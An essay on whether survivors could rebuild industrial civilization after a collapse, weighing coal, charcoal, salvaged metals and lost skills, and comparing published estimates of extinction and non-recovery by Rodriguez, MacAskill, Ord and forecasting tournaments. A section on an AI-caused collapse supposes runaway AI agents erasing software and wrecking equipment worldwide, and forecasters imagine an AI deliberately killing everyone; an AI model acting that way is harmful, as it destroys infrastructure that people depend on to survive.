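Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild civilization from its remains, considered whether a society could industrialize again if the coal were gone. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* gives his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He thought the best hope was to use wood for heat and renewable sources for electricity.

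Heat is the harder of the two, because making metal, glass, cement or artificial fertilizer usually takes very high temperatures. Mirrors can focus enough sunlight to boil water and drive a turbine, but Dartnell explains in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* that they would struggle to reach the temperatures inside a blast furnace and would depend on the local climate. His alternative is charcoal, which Britain used to smelt iron before it switched to coke. He told 80,000 Hours that Brazil still makes a large share of its steel with charcoal.

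By a rough calculation, charcoal could support an early industrial economy, but not one like today's. A modern charcoal furnace needs about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal to make a tonne of iron, and making that much charcoal takes around 3 tonnes of dry wood. If a hectare of forest grows 3 tonnes of wood a year, each tonne of annual iron production requires about one hectare. Britain made roughly 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850, so growing the wood would have taken about a tenth of its land. The world now makes about 1.3 billion tonnes a year, which would take a third of the world's forests. Survivors with cruder furnaces would need several times as much wood.

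Land would be plentiful at first, and Dartnell expects forests to spread over abandoned farms within a decade or two. As the population recovered, people would want that land for food again, and the price of wood would rise. This happened around English towns in Elizabethan times and helped push people toward coal. A society without coal would have to find another source of heat before wood became that expensive.

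Mechanical power is a different problem. In a passage in *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell asks whether anyone could have tested the first wasteful steam engines without cheap coal. Early engines turned only about 1% of their fuel's energy into useful work, so they made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. James Watt's design was much more efficient. According to *Wood to Coal*, he and his partner Matthew Boulton built almost 500 engines, which drove cotton mills and blew air into furnaces as well as pumping out mines.

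Survivors with a good textbook could start with a steam engine like Watt's. They might not need steam for the first factories, since a water wheel can drive a hammer, a loom or a lathe. Dartnell also imagines a windmill that looks medieval but turns a generator, because the generator's magnets and copper wire are simple once somebody knows how they work. New solar panels would have to come later, because they need extremely pure silicon, and a society that could make it would already have plenty of energy.

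A few countries have industrialized with little coal. According to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, Argentina and Brazil first relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas. But like Norway, they could import machines from countries that had industrialized with coal. Each of Dartnell's substitutes works, but nobody has run a whole economy on them without help from fossil-fueled industry elsewhere. So his "maybe" seems right for a world with no coal, but too pessimistic for one with as much coal as ours.

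### Metals, machines and books in the ruins

Hoyle's point about ores is weaker than his point about coal, because iron, unlike coal, isn't destroyed when people use it. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that people could still work the steel from a skyscraper after 1,000 years. Even a girder that had rusted through would be a very rich ore, which survivors could smelt like rock from a mine. The advantage is greater for copper, since old electrical wire is almost pure and a typical copper mine today digs ore that is less than 1% copper.

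The world has roughly 4 tonnes of steel in use for every living person. If a tenth of humanity survived, each survivor would inherit about 40 tonnes, or more than 350 years' supply at the rate Britain made iron per person in 1850. Survivors would only need to melt sound steel to reuse it, and they could do this with electricity. Melting takes about 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so a small hydroelectric plant with an average output of one megawatt could in theory melt around 17,500 tonnes a year. The metals in electronics would be much harder to salvage because each device contains tiny amounts of many elements.

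Concrete would be less useful. Dartnell points out that people can't easily turn old concrete into new structures, and making fresh cement takes a lot of heat. Modern reinforced concrete can begin to deteriorate after 20 years, so many buildings and bridges would become dangerous within a few generations.

How long a machine lasts depends mostly on its weakest part. Gasoline goes bad within a year or so, and tires crack within a couple of decades. Solar panels can produce useful power for more than 30 years, but the electronics that connect them to household wiring often fail much sooner. Simple machines can last far longer if maintained. A steam engine that Boulton and Watt supplied in 1812 to pump water at Crofton, in southern England, could still do the job two centuries later. Even a broken car engine would be valuable, because a mechanic could take it apart and see how the pistons turn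 the crank.

Damp and mold could ruin a library's books within decades of its roof failing. Skills can disappear faster than books. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, quoted in MacAskill's notes, writes that after rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually stopped making complex tools. Their bone tools had vanished by about 3,500 years ago. A small, isolated group has fewer experts and fewer chances to relearn what it forgets. Survivors would do better if their communities could stay in contact, even if each could feed itself.

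### What an AI-caused collapse would leave behind

None of the three example disasters is severe enough to cause civilization to collapse by itself. But Moersdorf and colleagues list coordinated cyberattacks and an extreme pandemic among the four main ways the world could lose its electrical infrastructure, and AI could contribute to either. They add that cyberattacks on power grids have been fairly limited so far, and that the pandemic would have to be much deadlier than COVID-19.

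A nuclear war would burn cities and factories, and smoke might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years, though scientists disagree about how severe the cooling would be. Even then, much would survive elsewhere. In his notes, MacAskill counts at least 230,000 libraries in countries not allied with a nuclear power. Hiroshima recovered quickly and by 1955 had more people than before the bomb, but the rest of Japan helped it rebuild.

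A pandemic would leave machines, fields and libraries intact while killing people who knew how to use them. If it killed 90% of humanity and the food stores survived, reserves that now last four to seven months could in principle feed the remaining people for three to six years. That would give them time to learn to farm. They might still lose a crucial skill if only a few hundred people had it before the pandemic.

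By contrast, a much larger version of the outage would leave nearly everyone alive at first, but without power or fuel deliveries. Recovery would depend on whether the AI agents had only erased software or had also wrecked equipment. American researchers showed in 2007 that a cyberattack could destroy a large diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting and reconnecting it at the wrong moments. Large transformers take 12 to 24 months to replace today, even with working factories. If engineers couldn't restore the grid before food ran out, starvation could cause society to collapse even if the damage was repairable.

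*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the opposite case, where all farming stops but infrastructure is undamaged. It finds that the United States could live off its large food reserves while factories began producing alternative foods, and might keep most of its industry running without trade. The scenario is deliberately extreme, but it suggests that working industry can partly make up for lost farms. Using farms to make up for lost industry would take much longer, so the outage is more dangerous than it would appear from the undamaged fields and buildings.

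AI could also leave survivors with machines they don't trust. Many modern tractors, pumps and factory tools won't run without working software, and people might be afraid to restart any computer that the agents had reached. Older machines with mechanical controls would then be more useful than newer ones. Printed books would likewise be more useful than digital archives, which the agents might have erased or altered.

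### Leaving coal and practical knowledge for survivors

Keeping more coal in the ground would do little for the survivors of an AI disaster in the next few decades, because they would already have far more than they could dig. It would help more if civilization collapsed much later, or collapsed twice. Surface mines probably supply less than half of the world's coal, so at present rates their reserves should last at least another 80 years. Better clean technology would slow this depletion and limit climate change, so it is worth having even if nobody ever needs the coal to rebuild.

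Buying coal mines to close them is less promising. The buyer may have to pay to clean up the land and compensate the owner for lost royalties, and leases on American federal land generally require the holder to keep mining. Governments that wanted a reserve for survivors could protect a few shallow deposits in different parts of the world, including some coal suitable for making coke. Two mines the size of North Antelope Rochelle would hold more energy than the world's fossil fuels supplied from 1800 to 1850. The difficulty would be stopping later governments from mining the protected deposits.

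Storing practical knowledge seems like a better way to prepare for a collapse in the near future, when skills would be scarcer than coal. Ordinary libraries would help, but Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that their books mostly explain how people do things now. Survivors would need instructions for working up to those methods from whatever tools they had left. A few ideas could save centuries of trial and error. Dartnell's favorite is that microbes cause disease, along with directions for making glass and then a microscope so that people can check for themselves.

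Much of the material for the manual already exists. While writing *The Knowledge*, Dartnell downloaded about 10 gigabytes of guides to simple technology, mostly written for poor rural areas. He found 80% of it useless and about 5% extremely valuable, so the main task would be selecting and organizing the useful parts. The manual should come with tools and seeds of traditional crops that farmers can save and replant.

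Somebody would also have to test the manual. The Future Fund, a grantmaker that closed in 2022, wanted to pay for "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild important technologies using only what survivors would have. Dartnell doubts that a drill could be fully realistic, since rebuilding a society takes thousands of people and perhaps several generations. Smaller tests would still be useful. For example, a dozen people who had never built a generator could try to make one from scrap metal and the printed instructions, and the manual's writers could then add any missing steps. Dartnell admits that his own book makes some jobs look easier than they are and covers mathematics in a single footnote.

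## Published estimates of unrecoverable collapse

No society has ever rebuilt industry after a worldwide collapse, so published estimates of the chance of failure rest on judgment, simple models and loosely similar cases from history. People also quote the estimates as if they were interchangeable, when they answer four different questions:

1. How likely is a global catastrophe?
2. If there is a catastrophe, how likely is civilization to collapse?
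3. If civilization collapses, how likely is humanity to die out soon afterward?
4. If people survive the collapse, how likely are they never to regain advanced technology and large-scale organization?

If the answers are $p_1$ to $p_4$, then

$$P(\text{unrecoverable collapse}) = p_1\,p_2\,(1-p_3)\,p_4,$$

and the chance that humanity dies out soon after a collapse is $p_1 p_2 p_3$. Suppose the four answers are 10%, 5%, 1% and 5%. The chance of an unrecoverable collapse is then about 0.025%, so someone who mistook $p_4$ for it would overstate the danger two-hundredfold.

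The word "collapse" is also ambiguous. As Roman explains in *Theories and Models*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter used it for a rapid and significant loss of a society's established political and social complexity. Societies have collapsed in this sense many times, but never worldwide.

### Extinction soon after a collapse

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) is probably the most detailed answer to the third question. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial food, water and power, for more than six months. She considers three catastrophes and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation of each.

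| | Half of humanity dies | 90% die | 99.99% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A pandemic | Nuclear war | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Survivors at first | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Other damage | None | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter |
| Survivors after the hardest years | 10–100 million, if civilization collapses | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
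| Extinction within a generation | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects people to fight over the remaining food until the population was small enough to live on it. The supplies would then last from a year to a decade or more, which would give survivors time to learn to farm, hunt and fish. Many wouldn't have to learn, because one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Even if only a tenth of them could continue, she expects more than 50 million to have the skills and resources to survive.

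Rodriguez also looked at European expeditions whose members starved in places where local people lived well, such as John Franklin's in the Arctic. The explorers lacked local knowledge, such as how to find seals' breathing holes. She searched a popular survival handbook for the information that would have saved them and found almost all of it. This is mildly reassuring, though applying such information is much harder than reading it.

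Models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia predict a nuclear winter that would cool much of the Northern Hemisphere by 10–30°C, making farming impossible there. The Southern Hemisphere would cool by 5–10°C, but Rodriguez expects people to go on farming in parts of Australia and New Zealand. The cold would last a decade at most. Scaling up roughly from an older study, she estimates that fallout from today's arsenals might make up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal, which is far too little to kill everyone.

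If only 800,000 people survived, they might be too scattered to have children outside their own small groups. If they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thinks many would manage this, since people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. She calls extinction in this case "fairly likely" in one sentence of the study, but that is evidently a slip, because she calls it unlikely in both the summary and the final judgment. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

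A calculation supports these judgments. If survivors live in $n$ separate groups, each with an independent probability $q$ of dying out, the probability that all of them die out is $q^n$. For 800,000 people in 80 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000 if each group has a 90% chance of dying out, and 45% if each has a 99% chance.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the groups fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some shared problem, such as a persistent pathogen, that raises each group's risk from 90% to 99.9%. The chance of extinction is then about 4.6%, more than 200 times as high as before. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared problems would make her figures too low, but thinks independence is a fair assumption for small, isolated groups because disasters rarely strike every region equally.

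AI might weaken that argument. Attackers could release a pathogen in many airports on the same day, and runaway agents could damage the same software on every continent. Still, the agents would do little direct harm to farmers without electricity, so an outage alone seems unlikely to bring the population anywhere near 80,000.

Commenters on Rodriguez's study disagree about whether a pandemic that killed half the population would cause a collapse at all. One finds the idea nonsensical, because the survivors would need half as much food and could keep only the best farms and power plants running. Another replies that frightened workers might stay away from those plants, and that soldiers probably couldn't replace them. The second commenter has the better case while the disease is still spreading, but the first does once it has ended.

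Another objection is that survivors might regain the ability to use nuclear or biological weapons before they had rebuilt courts, treaties or armies under firm command, and that many would want revenge. Rodriguez discusses such weapons only in the 90% case. She expects scattered groups to survive an attack with them, but she spent only an hour or two on conflict in that case, and no more than ten hours on any single topic.

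### Failing to recover at all

In a second study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez asked whether survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would regain industry before a natural disaster wiped them out. She expects farming to return within years, since several regions developed it independently once the climate became stable about 11,700 years ago. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so the timing of another is much harder to predict. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had an unusual combination of coal, high wages and scientific culture.

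Rodriguez assumed for her central estimate that an agricultural society takes 10,000 years on average to industrialize. For a pessimistic estimate, she assumed that industry had only a one-in-ten chance of arising as early as it did, which raises the average to 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster the descendants of a modern society would industrialize.

| What changes the speed of recovery | Multiplier |
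|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover goods and machines | 0.5–1.5 |
| Surviving books and knowledge | 1.1–2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5–10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 |

Together, the multipliers make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast as the first industrialization. Recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years by her central estimate and 1,000 to 33,000 years by the pessimistic one.

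Most of the acceleration comes from the multiplier for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the combined multiplier ranges from about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could be slower than development was the first time. The institutions and values multiplier is also the most likely to shrink if survivors spend centuries as hunter-gatherers, who would have little use for property law or the scientific method.

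The last step compares the time needed with the natural risk of extinction. If recovery takes $m$ years on average and a natural extinction would come after $T$ years on average, and both could happen at any time, then

$$P(\text{recovery comes first}) = \frac{T}{T+m}.$$

The genus *Homo* has survived long enough to suggest a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 per year. With $T$ = 870,000 and $m$ = 10,000, the chance of recovery is about 99%. After allowing for faster progress, Rodriguez gives a range of 97% to 99.99%.

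The evidence from our own species alone covers a shorter period and is consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 14,000 per year. At that rate, the chance of recovery falls to between 81% and 99% by her central estimate, and between 32% and 93% by her pessimistic one. But 1 in 14,000 is an upper limit, and the research she cites suggests the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, so the lowest figures are much too pessimistic as best guesses.

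The more serious weakness is that the model includes only one way to fail, natural extinction, and assumes that survivors who avoid it will eventually industrialize. It would treat a society that could never grow enough food to support inventors as one that had not recovered yet. The model also stops at the first recovery, although Rodriguez doubts that resources would last through many collapses. If each recovery had a 95% chance of success, a civilization that collapsed five times would have only a 77% chance of recovering every time.

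Rodriguez wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that it was outdated and that parts were probably substantially wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. She gave no new figure. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview that predates the warning, she guessed that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most.

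Population growth is another uncertain part of the estimate. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that at the 1960s growth rate of about 2.2% a year, a population would grow tenfold in roughly a century. At the slower rate she associated with farming societies, it would take about 240 years. That slower rate is still almost 1% a year, while the world's population grew by only about 0.04% a year in the millennia before 1700, a rate at which tenfold growth takes about 5,800 years. Survivors with empty land and some knowledge of hygiene could grow in number much faster, as settlers in colonial North America did, but this isn't guaranteed.

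The essay *irrecoverable collapse* goes further, arguing that the population might never rebound. It relies on *Depopulation and Longtermism*, in which Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that population does not automatically grow and that technological progress depends on having enough people. A commenter on Rodriguez's second study had already answered a similar worry about birth rates by arguing that communities that have more children make up a growing share of the population, so low fertility should eventually correct itself. This reply works well over thousands of years but less well over a few generations, when a small population could lose skills it needs.

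### What Ord, MacAskill and Denkenberger estimated

Ord's one-in-six estimate is broader than any of the four because it covers every kind of existential catastrophe. Ord didn't assume that a disaster had already happened, but he assumed that people would respond to growing dangers. Without serious efforts to reduce those dangers, he thought the risk would be about one in three.

Ord also put the existential risk from nuclear war and from climate change at about one in 1,000 each. Collapse presumably accounts for a good part of both, but he did not publish a separate estimate of its share. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that such numbers show only the right order of magnitude, so we can't calculate collapse's share by subtracting one estimate from another.

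MacAskill answers the fourth question more directly. His quick estimate in *What We Owe the Future*, as other researchers cite it, is that if civilization collapsed and people survived, the chance of recovery would be roughly 95% with coal still available and 90% without it. This is a considered judgment rather than the output of a model, and the 5% chance of failure with coal is much higher than most of Rodriguez's range.

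David Denkenberger, who directs the disaster-food organization ALLFED, at first modeled recovery from collapse explicitly. He later estimated how much a catastrophe would reduce the value of the long-term future instead, because a catastrophe could also lead to totalitarian rule or to AI with worse values. *Long-Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (2021), by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, drew partly on their poll of the audience at a 2018 conference in San Francisco about how much a complete loss of industry would reduce humanity's potential.

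An answer of 10% to that question could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing everything or the certain loss of a tenth, so it can't be used as the probability of an unrecoverable collapse. The paper's best-known percentages come from comparing ways to spend money. With the poll's answers, the model gives about 88% confidence that the 30-millionth dollar spent on preparing for a loss of industry would do more good than spending on AI safety. With one author's inputs, the confidence is about 50%.

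### What forecasters expected from AI

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated various risks and tried to change one another's minds. Some were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and others were experts. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%.

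A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figure by their catastrophe figure gives 18%, and the same calculation for the experts gives 25%. Neither percentage is the chance that an AI catastrophe leads to an unrecoverable collapse.

Two forecasters could both give the superforecasters' figures, and so the same ratio of 18%, while disagreeing about how extinction would happen. One might think all the extinction risk comes from an AI system that deliberately kills everyone, and so expect no extinctions through collapse. The other might think it all comes from starvation after a power failure. Stopping the AI system would remove the extinction risk the first forecaster expects, but might not remove the risk the second expects.

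The ratio also leaves out cases in which people survive but never rebuild, and any extinction after 2100. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity might not cause a collapse. Even as an estimate of the chance of extinction given a catastrophe, the ratio is approximate, because the ratio of a group's two medians may differ from the median of its members' own ratios.

The figures also reflect what people thought in 2022. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters' underestimate of the speed of progress is a good reason not to treat their figures as current, though it doesn't prove that they also underestimated the danger.

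Later forecasts have not separated collapse from extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Each figure covers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse, which was defined very strictly as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below a million, for at least a million years.

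*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a larger group of 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". People could be permanently disempowered while factories kept running, so this figure is even less informative about collapse.

| Source | Estimate | Event | Condition | Horizon | Method |
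|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez, 2020 | Very unlikely | Extinction | Collapse after 90% of people die | About a generation | Simple calculations and judgment |
| Rodriguez, 2020 | Fairly unlikely | Extinction | Collapse after 99.99% die | About a generation | Simple calculations and judgment |
| Rodriguez, written 2019–20 | 97–99.99% | Industry returns before natural extinction | Survivors live by hunting and gathering | No fixed limit | Model, now outdated |
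| MacAskill, 2022 | About 95% with coal, 90% without | Recovery | Civilization has collapsed | No fixed limit | Judgment |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 from all causes, 1 in 10 from AI | Existential catastrophe | None | 100 years | Judgment |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 forecasts | 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (experts) | AI kills over 10% of humanity | None | To 2100 | Tournament |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 forecasts | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) | AI causes extinction | None | To 2100 | Tournament |
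| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024 | 0.12% (skeptics), 20% (concerned) | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | None | To 2100 | Structured debate |

None of these sources estimates the chance that an AI disaster would cause civilization to collapse, or the chance that survivors of an AI-caused collapse would never recover. Suppose an AI disaster has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 5% chance of causing collapse. This route then adds 0.025 percentage points of existential risk using MacAskill's 5% chance of failing to recover, or 0.015 using the most pessimistic end of Rodriguez's headline range. If the chance of collapse were 0.1%, MacAskill's figure would add only 0.0005 points. The published work is mostly about recovery, but its disagreement on that question changes the result less than an unexamined guess about the chance of collapse does.

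Estimates of recovery are often vague about what level of development counts as recovered. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* states that very little research goes beyond the chance of an eventual recovery to cover what would happen next. A society with steam engines might count as recovered by one standard but still be centuries away from computers.

### How few people could rebuild a population?

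The size of the smallest group that could repopulate the world is one of the less controversial inputs to these estimates. Rodriguez uses a minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000 people. One of her examples is the Ashkenazi Jews, who number about 10 million today and descend from a population of around 350 that lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly.

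This is good evidence that a population can descend from a small number of ancestors without fatal genetic problems, but much weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone, because the medieval Ashkenazim lived among millions of other Europeans and could trade with them. The smallest successful animal population Rodriguez found was a group of 40 tigers, which needed a lot of human help.

Biologists who allow for bad weather, disease and other accidents usually get larger numbers. A 2007 review by Traill, Bradshaw and Brook found a median minimum viable population of about 4,200 across more than 200 species. Humans can store food and plan for winter, so the figure may be too high for us. The range matters when comparing forecasts because a surviving population of 4,000 would count as extinct in the forecasting tournament, though Rodriguez would consider it large enough to repopulate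 the world.

### What past collapses show

The Black Death is the closest historical match for a very deadly pandemic. According to A Happier World, whose video script summarizes MacAskill's chapter on collapse, the plague killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans and about a tenth of the world's population. Beckstead used higher global figures. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but its technology and economy continued to develop. *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020) argues that civilization would probably survive similar events, because even this death rate did not cause collapse across the continent.

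This is useful evidence for the first two questions, because it shows that half the people in a region can die without farming or government disappearing. But most medieval Europeans grew food close to home and did not need a distant power station to pump their water. The Black Death provides almost no evidence on the fourth question, because Europe never collapsed.

The end of Roman rule in the West is a better example of lost complexity. Rome had been the first city to reach a million people, and its population didn't pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. Builders largely stopped making concrete and didn't use it widely again until the nineteenth century, more than a thousand years later, even though they could still examine an excellent example in the Pantheon.

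Yet Rome's decline was gradual, and many people left the cities rather than dying. The eastern half of the empire survived for nearly another thousand years and preserved much of the old learning. Historians disagree about the causes of the decline. *mapping out collapse research* describes how Edward Gibbon's explanation, that Romans had lost their civic virtue, shaped the field for generations before scholars rejected it as too simple. Without an agreed cause, it is hard to tell which modern societies could collapse in the same way.

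An earlier collapse struck the eastern Mediterranean between about 1200 and 1150 BC. The palace states of Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire fell, while Egypt and Assyria survived but were weaker. Greece lost writing for several centuries. It recovered partly because its neighbors still had what it had lost. For example, the Greeks regained writing by adapting the Phoenician alphabet.

Even a long list of such recoveries could not rule out a modest chance of failure. Suppose historians found 20 independent collapses, all followed by recovery. If the true chance of failure were 14%, 20 recoveries in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. The record would be compatible with anything from a negligible risk to one nearly three times MacAskill's. The real cases are not independent, and historians often call a region recovered when a different people has built a new state there.

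### Whether history applies to a connected world

Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, doubts that people today would fare as well after a collapse as many Romans did. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he uses "Goliaths" for large societies in which a few people dominate the rest. He argues that ordinary people often benefited when such societies fell, because they escaped taxes and forced labor and could support themselves by farming. He thinks a modern collapse would be more dangerous because it could be global, states have nuclear weapons, and most people depend on distant suppliers and no longer know how to grow their own food. Kemp does not consider such a collapse inevitable, and wants fewer nuclear weapons, lower emissions and more democratic societies.

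An experiment cited by Rodriguez shows how connections can create fragility. Participants chose how much spare capacity to keep at an imaginary power company supplying ten cities. Some could also send surplus power from one city to another. In computer simulations, the connected systems were 35 times as likely as the unconnected ones to fail in all ten cities at once, presumably because their managers relied on sharing and kept too little in reserve. Real grids have engineers and regulators who try to prevent this, so the ratio doesn't apply to them directly. But connections can make real grids fragile in the same way, and the outage scenario would work through that fragility.

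Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that the effect would reverse after a collapse. Once trade and travel had stopped, a failed harvest or an outbreak in one place would no longer affect everyone else. Connections could therefore make collapse more likely but the extinction of all survivors less likely. They would also make recovery slower than in many past cases, because no undamaged neighboring society would be left to supply tools, teachers or an alphabet. Books and ruined machines could replace some of that help, but not a teacher who can correct an apprentice's mistakes.

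Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), is cautiously optimistic. In a summary posted under the script by A Happier World, Belfield says that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule out either. Belfield's view of recovery is compatible with Kemp's view of the deaths, since a collapse might kill 90% of humanity and still leave 800 million people to rebuild.

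Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's. The recovery estimates don't include this possibility because they cover only material recovery.
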